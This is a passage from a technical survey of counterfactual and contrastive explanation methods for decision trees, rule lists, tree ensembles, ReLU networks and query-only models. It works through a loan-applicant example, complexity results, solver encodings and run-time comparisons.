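No triple can be shorter, because guaranteeing a rejection takes three propositions and at least one more has to differ for approval. The smallest change the leaf search found was to cut her debt, but a triple built around debt needs five propositions, since it must also include that her income exceeds 2.5. The shortest pair of reasons and the smallest change can therefore involve different features. Years in the job also reappears, because θ ∧ χ has to guarantee the rejection itself, whereas the targeted AXp only had to rule out approval.

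Geibinger and colleagues also define a version that looks for the smallest change. Here θ ∧ χ must describe the whole input, so the program minimises the number of propositions that flip. For the applicant, changing debt and changing income then tie, because each crosses one threshold and the method ignores how far away the threshold is. A third version takes two actual inputs, one with each output, so it answers Miller's bi-factual question.

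They tested their program on small trees trained on public data, including measurements of iris flowers. The tree classified one flower as versicolor, and the foil was virginica. The shared context was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm. Within it, a petal width of at most 1.65 cm gives versicolor and a greater width gives virginica. (The paper's commentary says that a *longer* petal would have changed the species, but the formulas change the width.)

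Guaranteeing a short triple is computationally hard. Geibinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether a triple of a given size exists is complete for the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which means it is as hard as any other problem at that level. A solution to an NP problem is easy to check, but at the second level the check itself must cover every possible case. Here, it must establish that the triple's reasons guarantee the right outputs for *all* inputs. Geibinger and colleagues prove this result for the version with two actual inputs. For the two versions with one input, they prove it when the input and the answers are plain conjunctions, and leave the general case open.

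The proofs are about arbitrary formulas, and a single tree is easier. A program can check whether a conjunction guarantees an output by looking for a compatible leaf with a different output. The remaining difficulty is finding the shortest triple, because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of tests. The leaf search avoids this because it has only one candidate per leaf. It is better for an applicant who only wants to know what to change, but the formulas are worth the extra computation when she wants the rule behind the decision.

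### Adding constraints and writing queries

The leaf search treats features separately, but people's circumstances often link them. Suppose the applicant can pay off debt only from extra earnings, so her debt can fall by at most half as much as her income rises. To cut her debt by 0.5, she must then raise her income by 1, to 4, for a total change of 1.5. This is still less than the raise of 2 she would need for approval at her present debt.

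*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that accepts such conditions as linear inequalities. The tool also writes each path of the tree as a set of linear inequalities, adds the user's, and minimises the distance with a mixed-integer solver. The input can be incomplete. If the applicant leaves out her income, the answer is that the tree rejects her for any income up to 5 and approves her above that. Every answer is a set of linear constraints, so the user can refine it in a further query. Queries can also cover several models, such as this year's tree and last year's. In the paper's own comparison with 16 other methods, only ReasonX handled incomplete inputs or several models. The tool also accepts a tree fitted to imitate another model, but its answers are then accurate for that model only where the tree matches it.

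Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, let the user define what counts as an explanation. Their language, ExplAIner, extends an earlier one called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), whose name is unrelated to the foil of a contrastive question. Both languages describe partial inputs, in which some features are blank. ExplAIner's basic predicates state whether every way of filling in the blanks gives a positive output, or whether every way gives a negative one. An AXp is then a partial copy of the applicant's file that guarantees the output, but would no longer do so if any further feature were blanked.

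Arenas and colleagues prove that FOIL cannot define the AXp with the *fewest* features, even for decision trees, and that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query on trees is at least as hard as that level. ExplAIner adds a way to compare how many features two partial inputs fill in, and restricts how users can combine conditions. On trees, evaluating any given query then takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be made true. A companion language, Opt-FOIL, lets users request the best explanation under an order they choose, and computing it takes a polynomial number of calls.

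The models in ExplAIner have yes-or-no features and two outputs, so someone has to merge "reject" and "refer" into "not approve" before asking about approval. Thresholds also need care. If "income above 2.5" and "income above 5" become independent features, the program will check impossible applicants whose income is above 5 but not above 2.5. Such an applicant with a low debt would be referred, so the program would wrongly report that an income above 5 does not guarantee approval.

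### Rule lists

A *rule list* is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule whose conditions hold decides the output. The applicant's tree is equivalent to this list:

1. If debt is above 1.5, income is at most 5 and years are at most 4, reject.
2. Otherwise, if debt is above 1.5 and income is at most 5, refer.
3. Otherwise, if income is above 2.5, approve.
4. Otherwise, refer.

The applicant's income of 3 already meets the condition of rule 3, but she is rejected because rule 1 comes first. A program that only looked for the smallest change satisfying a rule for approve would therefore wrongly report that she needs no change. To reach rule 3, she has to make at least one condition false in each earlier rule. Working five years gets her past rule 1, but then rule 2 refers her. Cutting her debt to 1.5 or raising her income above 5 gets her past both rules, which matches the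 result of the leaf search.

Rule 1 has three conditions that could fail and rule 2 has two, so there are six combinations to try. Each combination gives limits for each feature, so the program can handle it like a leaf. But the number of combinations multiplies with each earlier rule. Ten earlier rules with three conditions each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, many of them overlapping or contradictory.

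Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that even deciding whether at least one input gets a given output from a rule list is NP-hard, so probably no method avoids this growth in every case. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a rule list. The puzzle has many conditions, each of which requires at least one of several statements to be true. Each condition becomes a rule that outputs reject when all of its statements are false, and the last rule outputs approve for everything else. Some input gets approve exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to check this for rule lists would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Finding a single AXp is also NP-hard for rule lists, but takes polynomial time for trees.

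Each rule in a rule list is easy to read, but the inputs a late rule covers depend on all the rules before it. In practice, the hardness matters less than the proof suggests. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva translated rule lists into logical formulas and found that SAT solvers explained the outputs of realistic lists very efficiently. In most cases, the solvers could list every AXp and CXp.

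## Tree ensembles and small neural networks solved exactly

*Tree ensembles* combine the outputs of many decision trees and remain among the most accurate models for data in tables, such as loan files. A *random forest* trains each tree on a different random sample of the data. It then combines their predictions by counting one vote per tree (*hard voting*) or by adding the scores that the trees' leaves give to each output (*soft voting*). *Boosted* trees also add scores, but each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

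Suppose the lender uses three trees with one vote each:

- Tree A approves if debt is at most 1.5. With more debt, it approves an income above 5 and rejects a lower one.
- Tree B approves an income above 3.5. With a lower income, it rejects up to 2 years in the job and refers more than 2.
- Tree C approves more than 3 years in the job. With fewer years, it approves a debt of at most 0.5 and rejects a higher one.

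The applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 2 and 1 year in the job. She gets three votes for reject, and she needs two votes for approve.

### Why searching the leaves fails

Leaf search finds the smallest change that moves her into an approve leaf of one tree, but the other two trees may still reject her. The first five rows below show the smallest change needed to reach each approve leaf.

| Change | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Result |
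|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt down to 1.5 | approve | reject | reject | reject |
| Income above 5 | approve | approve | reject | approve |
| Income above 3.5 | reject | approve | reject | reject |
| Debt down to 0.5 | approve | reject | approve | approve |
| Years above 3 | reject | refer | approve | tie |
| Debt down to 1.5 and income above 3.5 | approve | approve | reject | approve |

If a unit of each feature counts the same, the smallest change in the first five rows is cutting debt by 1.5. The two changes in the last row together come to only slightly more than 1, but no leaf in any tree requires both.

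An exact search has to consider combinations of one leaf from each tree, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them. Twelve are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, such as a debt above 1.5 in tree A and at most 0.5 in tree C. Approve wins in nine of the other fifteen, and the last row of the table shows the one that requires the smallest change. Refer can never win, because only tree B has a refer leaf. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

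Many of those are contradictory too, but no known method avoids the growth in every case, because finding the nearest foil input is NP-hard for forests. This can be proved with the same logical puzzles as the hardness result for rule lists. Each of the puzzle's m conditions becomes a small tree that votes approve if at least one of the condition's statements is true, and another m − 1 trees always vote reject. The forest then approves an input only if all m condition trees vote approve, so some input is approved exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The puzzles are hard even with three statements per condition, so the trees can be tiny.

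### Integer programs

An integer program describes all the combinations without listing them. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, use an encoding that is easy to follow on the applicant's forest:

1. **Leaves.** Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the new input lands there and 0 otherwise. The variables of each tree must add up to 1.
2. **Thresholds.** The forest tests income only at 3.5 and 5, so a variable records which of three intervals the new income is in. Incomes in the same interval always reach the same leaves, so this loses nothing. If the variable for tree A's "debt above 1.5, income above 5" leaf is 1, then income must be in the top interval and debt above 1.5. Such conditions exclude the contradictory combinations.
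3. **Foil.** Adding up the votes (or scores) of the chosen leaves gives a total for each output. The total for approve must exceed the total for reject and also the total for refer, each by a small margin.
4. **Cost.** Moving income to the middle interval costs 0.5 and moving it to the top one costs 2. The solver minimises the sum of these costs over all features.

The third step makes the method targeted by using one constraint per rival, as in the linear case. The solver saves time by discarding many combinations at once. Once it has found the approved input at a distance of about 1, it can ignore every combination with more than 3 years in the job, because the extra years alone add 2 to the distance.

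Khouna and colleagues use a constraint solver, which accepts if-then conditions directly. In a mixed-integer linear program, these conditions have to be written as linear inequalities. If t is 1 when income is above 5 and 0 otherwise, then the inequality "leaf variable ≤ t" has the same effect as the condition on income in step 2. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) describes a similar method, published by Cui and colleagues in 2015, that uses a 0-or-1 variable for every leaf and every feature level.

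Parmentier and Vidal's program, OCEAN, needs far fewer binary variables. An input visits only one node at each depth of a tree, so one left-or-right variable per depth is enough to fix its path. For 100 trees of depth 5, that makes 500 binary variables instead of up to 3,200 with one per leaf. One unit of "flow" enters each tree at the top, and the variable at each depth sends all of it left or right. The flow variables can be continuous, since Parmentier and Vidal prove that they always come out as 0 or 1.

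OCEAN also encodes thresholds differently. It divides the income scale into three segments that fill in order, from 0 to 3.5, from 3.5 to 5, and above 5. A left turn at the threshold 5 keeps the third segment empty. A right turn fills the first two and puts at least a small amount in the third. The new income is the sum of the three amounts. On one dataset of census records, this encoding had 18,330 non-zero coefficients, compared with 163,605 for the older one. With trees of depth 8, the figures were 127,755 and 3,223,586.

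### Satisfiability

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) replaces the minimisation with a series of yes-or-no questions. Its program, MACE, writes the model as a logical formula and adds a formula for "the distance is at most δ". An *SMT* solver, which extends SAT solving to statements about numbers, then checks whether any input makes both formulas true.

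For the applicant, the search could first check for an approved input within a total change of 2 and find one. It would find none within 1, because her income has to exceed 3.5 and not just reach it. It would then find one within 1.5 and within 1.25, so the nearest approved input is between 1 and 1.25 away. Each check halves the remaining range, so if distances run from 0 to 1, ten checks locate the nearest approved input to within 0.001. Every check that finds no approved input also proves that none exists within that distance.

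Karimi and colleagues consider models with two possible outputs and define a counterfactual as any input whose output differs from that of the original input. To target a given output, such as "approve", one replaces the formula for this condition with "the output is approve" and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

MaxSAT solvers can minimise the distance directly. They accept *hard* clauses, which must hold, and *soft* clauses, which can be broken for a penalty. Hard clauses encode the trees and the vote. "Income stays at or below 3.5" becomes a soft clause with penalty 0.5, and "income stays at or below 5" becomes another with penalty 1.5. An income above 5 breaks both, for a total penalty of 2, which is the right distance. Raevskaya and Lehtonen introduced this method in 2025 for hard voting, and Khouna and colleagues extended it to soft voting, where the solver must compare sums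 of scores rather than just count votes.

### Run times

Parmentier and Vidal compared four methods on random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. They computed 20 explanations for each of eight datasets, with a limit of 900 seconds. *Feature tweaking*, the earlier method by Tolomei and colleagues, tries alternative paths in one tree at a time, similar to what the first five rows of the applicant's table show.

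| Method | Average time | Distance relative to the optimum | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 0.5–3 s | 1.0 | none |
| Cui and colleagues' method, reimplemented | 0.4–70 s | 1.0 | over the limit on 2 datasets |
| MACE | 16–41 s | 1.0–1.2 | over the limit on 4 datasets |
| Feature tweaking | 3–29 s | 1.4–31.7 | no valid answer on 2 datasets |

MACE sometimes returns distances above the optimum, presumably because it stops at a preset precision. Feature tweaking was no faster than OCEAN on any dataset, and in the worst case it proposed changes about thirty times larger than necessary. With 500 trees, OCEAN finished within two minutes even on the hardest dataset, while MACE and the older integer program ran for over five hours without finishing.

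Khouna and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with ten datasets and the same time limit, but also counted the time needed to build the optimisation problem. With soft voting, median times ranged across datasets from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for their constraint program and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Excluding build time, the two were about equally fast, and both finished on over 99% of queries. MaxSAT was the fastest with hard voting but lost that advantage with soft voting. MACE came first in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

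These tests provide little evidence about named foils. Nine of the ten datasets have two classes, so only one foil is possible, and Parmentier and Vidal always used the same one of two outputs as the foil. The tenth, a dataset of seeds, has three classes, and Khouna and colleagues picked the foil at random from the two the model had not chosen. On this dataset, the constraint program took a median of 1.6 seconds and OCEAN took 20.2. Each extra output adds only one constraint, so there is no obvious reason to expect much longer times with more classes, but one small dataset is not enough to confirm this.

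A counterfactual can be provably the nearest and still be unrealistic. On credit-card data, Parmentier and Vidal found that none of the 20 nearest counterfactuals resembled real cases of the desired class. To exclude such inputs, they add an *isolation forest*, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual inputs end up alone after few splits, so a short path marks an outlier. They train this forest on examples of the foil, encode its trees like the others, and require a minimum average path length. On the credit-card data, this raised the average distance to the counterfactual from 0.03 to 0.56 and the computing time from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. Giving an applicant the larger distance is more honest, since the forest's training data included hardly any examples near the closer inputs.

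### Answer sets

In *answer set programming*, the user writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) applies this method to random forests with two outputs. The program selects some of the forest's tests and flips their results, follows every tree to its new leaf, and counts the trees that no longer vote for the fact. It discards selections that change too few votes and ranks those with fewer flips higher. The answer is a minimal set of tests, like a CXp, and includes no distances or new values.

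Takemura and colleagues tested their method on 20 datasets, with 100 trees of depth up to 6 and a time limit of 100 seconds. It found one contrastive explanation in every case, whereas PyXAI, a tool based on SAT solving, did so in 60.8% of cases. When the task was to list *all* contrastive explanations, their method finished in 6.4% of cases and PyXAI in 42.6%. They attribute their method's low completion rate partly to memory, because the solver first writes out each rule for all possible combinations of values.

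The printed program has no rule linking different thresholds on the same feature, so, like ExplAIner, it can give wrong explanations based on impossible applicants. On the applicant's forest, it could make "income at most 5" and "years at most 3" false while leaving "income at most 3.5" and "years at most 2" true. Trees A and C would then approve, and the program would report that she needs both changes, although an income above 5 would make trees A and B approve without any extra years. A rule that orders the thresholds would fix this. For a named foil among three outputs, the program would also have to compare the votes for approve with those for each rival, because a tree that stops voting for reject may vote for refer.

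### Smoothing the trees

Lucic and colleagues chose speed and flexibility over proof with FOCUS, which, as Parmentier and Vidal describe it, approximates each split with a smooth *sigmoid* curve. The test "income above 3.5" no longer jumps from 0 to 1 but becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−s(i − 3.5)))

where s sets the steepness. With s = 2, the applicant's income of 3 gives 0.27, so a small raise moves the value and the program can follow the gradient. With s = 10, the curve is closer to the real test, but her value is only 0.007 and the slope is nearly flat. The program has to balance accuracy against a usable gradient.

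A gradient search can end at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the nearest overall. The smoothed forest may also classify an input as the foil when the original forest does not, so the result needs checking on the original trees. A failed search doesn't prove that the foil is unreachable. Neither of the two run-time comparisons included FOCUS, so feature tweaking's large errors are not evidence against FOCUS.

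### ReLU networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values it receives, plus a constant, and a *ReLU* unit outputs a = max(0, z). Karimi and colleagues write this as a choice between two cases:

(a = z and z ≥ 0) or (a = 0 and z < 0)

An integer program needs a variable b that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, plus a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0 on z:

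a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U·b, a ≤ z − L·(1 − b)

If b is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force a = z. If b is 0, the first and third force a = 0. The constraints on the foil's score are the same as for trees.

Once every b has a value, the whole network is linear and the search becomes a linear program. Take a network with two units, h₁ = max(0, i − 4) and h₂ = max(0, d − 1), and these scores:

reject = h₂

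refer = 0.3

approve = 2h₁ + 0.4

The applicant's scores are 1 for reject, 0.3 for refer and 0.4 for approve. There are four on-off patterns to check:

| h₁ | h₂ | Nearest approved input | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | debt just under 1.4 | just over 0.6 |
| off | off | debt of 1 | 1 |
| on | on | income just over 4.3 | just over 1.3 |
| on | off | income of 4, debt of 1 | 2 |

The best answer is to cut her debt to just under 1.4. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Each unit in a first layer switches on or off at a plane in the space of inputs, and each region between the planes has one pattern. With the applicant's three features, 50 planes create at most 20,876 regions, but with 50 features all 2⁵⁰ patterns are possible. Khouna and colleagues' intervals don't help here, because the planes can be slanted and so don't reduce to a list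 of thresholds for each feature.

Solvers avoid checking every pattern by working out which units cannot switch. If the applicant's total change is at most 0.5, her income stays at or below 3.5 and her debt at or above 1.5, so h₁ stays off and h₂ stays on. Solving one linear program then proves that no input within that distance is approved. Network *verifiers*, which check whether any input in a given region gets a certain output, can use the same shortcut. It works best for small regions, because more units can switch in larger ones. A distant foil requires a larger region, so a network that a verifier can handle for tiny changes may still be too large for an exact counterfactual search.

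### Which hardness results apply to a named foil

Research on the complexity of explanations often studies the *minimum change required*, the fewest features that must change to alter the output. It usually assumes yes-or-no features and two outputs, so the foil is "not the fact". *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2020 paper in which Barceló and colleagues proposed judging a model's interpretability by how efficiently a program can compute explanations for it. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues credit that paper with the polynomial-time result for single trees in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025).

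The table compares these results with what follows for a foil named among three or more outputs.

| Model | Any change of output | Named foil |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| One linear model | polynomial | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of trees | polynomial | polynomial |
| Any number of trees, even tiny ones | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Two linear models voting | NP-complete | NP-hard |
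| One ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-hard |

A model with two outputs is a special case of one with more, and Ordyniak and colleagues note that all their hardness results extend to any number of classes. Each efficient algorithm, however, needs its own argument that it extends. For a single tree, leaf search extends because it can be restricted to leaves that output the foil.

The efficient algorithm for a single linear model does not carry over to the case where the alternative is given. Bassan and colleagues prove that two linear models that vote are hard to explain by using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly a target T. One model votes yes if the chosen numbers add up to at least T, and the other if they add up to at most T, so both vote yes only if the sum is T. The same construction works for a single linear classifier with three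 outputs. Suppose approve outscores reject only if the sum is at least T, and outscores refer only if the sum is at most T. Deciding whether any input gets approve then solves the subset-sum problem. If any change of output will do, the problem is easy, because the program can check one rival at a time for an input where it outscores the original output. The hardness comes from features that can only be 0 or 1, so it doesn't contradict the efficient methods for linear models with continuous features.

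If the number of trees is fixed, the program can list the leaf combinations after all. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768 combinations, and five have about 34 million. Listing also works for more than two classes, because the program can keep only the combinations in which the foil wins. Ordyniak and colleagues leave open whether their own algorithms for ensembles extend to that case. However, the running time of listing has the number of trees in the exponent, and both papers give results that make it unlikely that any algorithm can remove it in general. If the trees are also small, the number of trees can be separated from the size of the input. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

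Ordyniak and colleagues also show that short answers are easier to find for any model that computes its output quickly. With yes-or-no features, a program can flip every set of up to k features and check the output each time. For 50 features and k = 3, that takes 20,875 checks. The same search works for a named foil, since the program can check for "approve" instead of any change. It needs no access to the model's structure. With numerical features, the program would also have to choose the new values.

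Guarantees are harder. Checking whether fixing certain features guarantees the output is easy for a single tree, but for forests of any size, Bassan and colleagues list this check as complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to verify. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the output is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Both results are about guaranteeing the fact. When there are only two outputs, guaranteeing the fact also rules out the foil, so the problems again remain hard when the foil is named.

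## Models that can only be queried

If the lender buys its decisions from another company, the explainer can only query the model, as with most commercial language models. We use the three-tree forest from the last section as the hidden model so that we can check the answers. The nearest approved input has an income just above 3.5 and a debt of 1.5.

The program can fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates the hidden one near the applicant, and explain the surrogate. Alternatively, it can search directly for an input that the hidden model approves.

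### Foil trees

In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018), van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues use a small decision tree as the surrogate. For the applicant, the procedure is:

1. Record the fact (reject) and the foil (approve).
2. Generate inputs near the applicant, or take them from an existing dataset.
3. Query the model on each input and label it "approve" or "not approve".
4. Train a decision tree on these labels, giving more weight to inputs closer to the applicant.
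5. Find the leaf that contains the applicant.
6. Among the leaves labelled "approve", pick the one with the fewest tests between it and her leaf.
7. Drop the tests that the two paths share, merge those on the same feature, and report the remaining conditions for the foil.

The tree might first test whether debt is above 1.5 and, if so, output "not approve". Otherwise, it might output "approve" if income is above 3.5 and "not approve" if it isn't. The answer is then that approval requires a debt of at most 1.5 and an income above 3.5, which is correct. In a real run, both thresholds would be slightly off because the tree can only place them between two sampled values.

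Step 6 counts tests and ignores the size of the changes, so it can miss the nearest foil leaf, as happened with the lender's single tree. The leaf it picks may also contain few samples or many misclassified ones. Robeer's code package, *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (2018), can therefore also pick the leaf with the most foil samples or the most informative leaf. By default, the package uses the second most likely output as the foil, so a user who wants a different foil must set it by hand.

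Van der Waa and colleagues tested foil trees on three small datasets (iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease) with four types of model. On average, an explanation contained 1.33 conditions and took at most about a tenth of a second. *Fidelity*, the surrogate's agreement with the model on unseen cases, averaged 0.93. They measured it by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of predicted foils that are correct with the share of actual foils that the tree finds. Against the true labels, the trees scored 0.92. For three of the four models on the diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (Robeer, 2018) reports a similar fidelity of 94% and explanations averaging 1.19 in length, compared with 5.37 for non-contrastive ones.

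### When the foil is rare

In van der Waa and colleagues' tests, the foil was always the second most likely output, which should make it fairly common near the case. A foil that a user names can be much rarer. If the model approves 1% of the sampled inputs, 1,000 queries give about 10 approved examples, and the number can easily be 4 or 16 by chance. A tree that never outputs "approve" would match the model's output on 99% of the samples, but it has no foil leaf, so it can't provide the explanation. Its F1 score for the foil would be zero, so F1 is a better measure here than overall agreement.

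Ten examples also locate a threshold poorly. If the incomes of the approved samples are spread evenly over the 10,000 above the true cut-off, the lowest of 10 is on average about 900 above the cut-off, and the lowest of 100 is about 100 above it. But getting 100 approved examples takes 10,000 queries. If the model approves only 0.1% of the samples, 1,000 queries have a 37% chance of finding no approved input. Giving the few foil examples more weight balances the training data but adds no information about where the boundary lies.

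Knowing one case that received the foil helps the search. Suppose the explainer knows of an approved applicant with an income of 6, a debt of 1 and 4 years in the job. The program can repeatedly halve the line between the rejected applicant and this one, much as MACE halves a range of distances, keeping a rejected point at one end and an approved one at the other. After ten queries it reaches an income of 4.5, a debt of 1.5 and 2.5 years. One more query shows that the model still approves with the years set back to 1. The remaining changes add up to 2, twice the minimum, but the program needed only eleven queries to find them.

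### Rule surrogates and direct search

LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) present in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, also fits a decision tree, but collects its samples with a *genetic algorithm*. The algorithm starts from copies of the applicant's input, randomly changes some values, swaps others between inputs, and keeps the inputs with the highest fitness. LORE was built for models with two outputs. With a named foil, the fitness of an input z would be

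[model gives z the foil] + 1 − d(x, z) − [z = x]

where each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the distance d to the applicant x is between 0 and 1. Any input with the foil scores at least 1 and any other scores less than 1. A second run collects inputs that do not receive the foil, so the tree gets a balanced sample. Until the first foil appears, however, the formula favours inputs close to the applicant, which is the wrong direction if the foil is far away.

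In their main experiments, Guidotti and colleagues generated 1,000 samples over ten generations, which takes up to about 10,000 queries. The tree's fidelity on these samples was 0.993, but when they built counterfactual inputs from its rules, the model gave the predicted output for only 59% of them. Four simpler ways of choosing the samples gave between 35% and 50%. A counterfactual input lies just across the tree's boundary, where a small error in a threshold is enough to make it wrong, so high fidelity over the whole sample is weak evidence that these inputs are correct. Querying the model once on each proposed input would catch these failures.

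Direct search avoids this problem because the model has labelled whatever input the search returns. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) describes Growing Spheres, a method that first samples a small ball around the input. If any input in the ball has a different output, the method shrinks the ball until none does. It then samples successive thin layers outwards until it finds an input with a different output. Finally, it resets the changed features to their original values one at a time, smallest change first, for as long as the output stays different. For the applicant, both the search and the resetting must test for "approve" rather than for any different output.

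In a test on news articles with 58 features, Laugel and colleagues sampled 10,000 inputs per layer, with layers 0.001 thick. At that setting, reaching a foil at a distance of 0.05 would take about 50 layers and half a million queries. Smaller samples need fewer queries per layer but can miss the foil. At a Euclidean distance of 0.75 from the applicant, only about 0.4% of directions lead to approval, so a sample of 100 inputs has a 67% chance of missing them all, and a sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance. If the sample misses them all, the program moves outwards and reports a more distant input as the nearest.

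Genetic algorithms can also search for the counterfactual input itself. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) lists CERTIFAI (2019) and MOC (2020) among the methods that do this using only queries. Each generation starts from the best inputs found so far, so the search makes fewer queries in unpromising directions than uniform sampling does. However, the best input it finds is not guaranteed to be the nearest counterfactual.

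| | Queries per explanation | Agreement with the model | Effect of the random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil tree | one per sample | fidelity 0.93 | moves thresholds, can change the tree |
| LORE | up to about 10,000 | fidelity 0.993, but 59% for counterfactual inputs | changes some of the features in the rules |
| Growing Spheres | 10,000 per layer in the news test | certain for the input returned | changes the input returned |
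| Genetic search | population size times generations | certain for the input returned | changes the input returned |

The figures come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Guidotti and colleagues measured how the seed affects LORE by explaining each case ten times and comparing the features in the resulting rules. They used the *Jaccard coefficient*, the number of features that two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. For a neural network on German credit data, LORE averaged 0.69 and Anchor, another rule-based method, averaged 0.53. An applicant who asked twice could therefore be given partly different features. The comparison covered only the rules for the fact, and the counterfactual rules may vary more or less. Running any of these methods with several seeds and keeping the nearest confirmed input takes more queries but cannot make the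 answer worse.

### Spending fewer queries

*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) combines Bayesian estimation with stochastic optimisation. It estimates where the decision boundary lies and prioritises querying the most informative inputs. Guerrero and Rojas report that it needs fewer evaluations than existing methods.

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) presents DensityFlow, which instead uses its queries to train a local surrogate that imitates a group of hidden models. DensityFlow needed fewer queries than two competing methods, and its share of valid counterfactuals levelled off after a small number of queries. These counts exclude queries made after training, so checking the final counterfactuals would take more queries.

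A third option is to learn the search itself. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which change to make next. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) found that such a program trained faster and produced significantly more valid counterfactuals when its input included the class of the case. With several possible foils, it would presumably need to know the foil too. The training queries pay off only if many people ask for explanations of the same model. (*DISCOVER* (2026) also works with any model, but looks for counterfactuals of whole groups of inputs, which would not answer a single applicant's question.)

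### Shapley values for a contrast

A program can also compute a contrastive attribution from queries if the interface returns scores. The usual method, which comes from game theory, is to start at a reference input, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much the score changes with each switch. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so a feature's *Shapley value* is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

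The scores here are the forest's votes, and the reference is the approved applicant with an income of 6, a debt of 1 and 4 years. Votes for reject minus votes for approve are −3 for the reference and 3 for the rejected applicant. Switching the reference's income to the rejected applicant's raises the difference by 1, then switching debt adds 2, and then switching years adds 3. Averaged over all six orders, income adds 2.5, debt adds 1 and years add 2.5.

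To include the foil in this calculation, one can either divide the score difference or divide a single score and take the references from cases that received the foil. The table shows why the choice matters.

| Score divided | Reference (income, debt, years) | Income | Debt | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject − approve | Typical applicant, also rejected (4, 3, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
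| Reject | Approved applicant (6, 1, 4) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Reject − approve | Approved applicant (6, 1, 4) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Reject − approve | Close approved applicant (4, 1.5, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The first row explains why the model favours reject over approve more strongly for her than for a typical applicant. The second explains why her reject score is higher than an approved applicant's, and doesn't use the approve score. For example, with 4 years in the job, lowering income from 6 to 3 changes tree B's vote from approve to refer, which hurts her chances of approval but leaves the reject score unchanged. With three or more outputs, answering "why reject rather than approve?" therefore requires both the score difference and approved references. If a model has two outputs and a single score, that score already contains the contrast, and only the reference has to be chosen.

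Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that Shapley values for a set of references are the average of the values for each reference, and argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose the set. They explain why a model rejected a high-income borrower at Lending Club, an online lender. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk of default. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, these contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11.

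The exact calculation needs the score for every combination of the two inputs' features. For m features, that is 2ᵐ queries per reference, or 8 for the applicant's 3 features but over a million for 20 features. With 100 references, 20 features would take over 100 million queries. Sampling takes far fewer. One random order takes m + 1 queries, so one order for each of 100 references takes 2,100 queries with 20 features. Dividing the score difference takes no extra queries if each query returns all the scores.

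Sampling makes the result uncertain. Merrick and Taly give the 95% confidence interval as the average ± 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the sampled values and N is their number, so halving the interval takes four times as many samples. For a model of bicycle rentals, the estimated contribution of the hour of day was −10 with 100 references, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Even an exact average can mislead. The hour had the largest contribution for over 60% of the references, but its positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled out.

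Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, object that the average accepted applicant may have little in common with the person asking. They instead use the 100 nearest training cases with the other outcome as references. They also report whether the references have higher or lower values of each feature on average, because a Shapley value doesn't show which way to change the feature. In the last row of the table, which uses a close reference, employment's contribution drops to zero because this approved applicant has been in the job no longer than she has.

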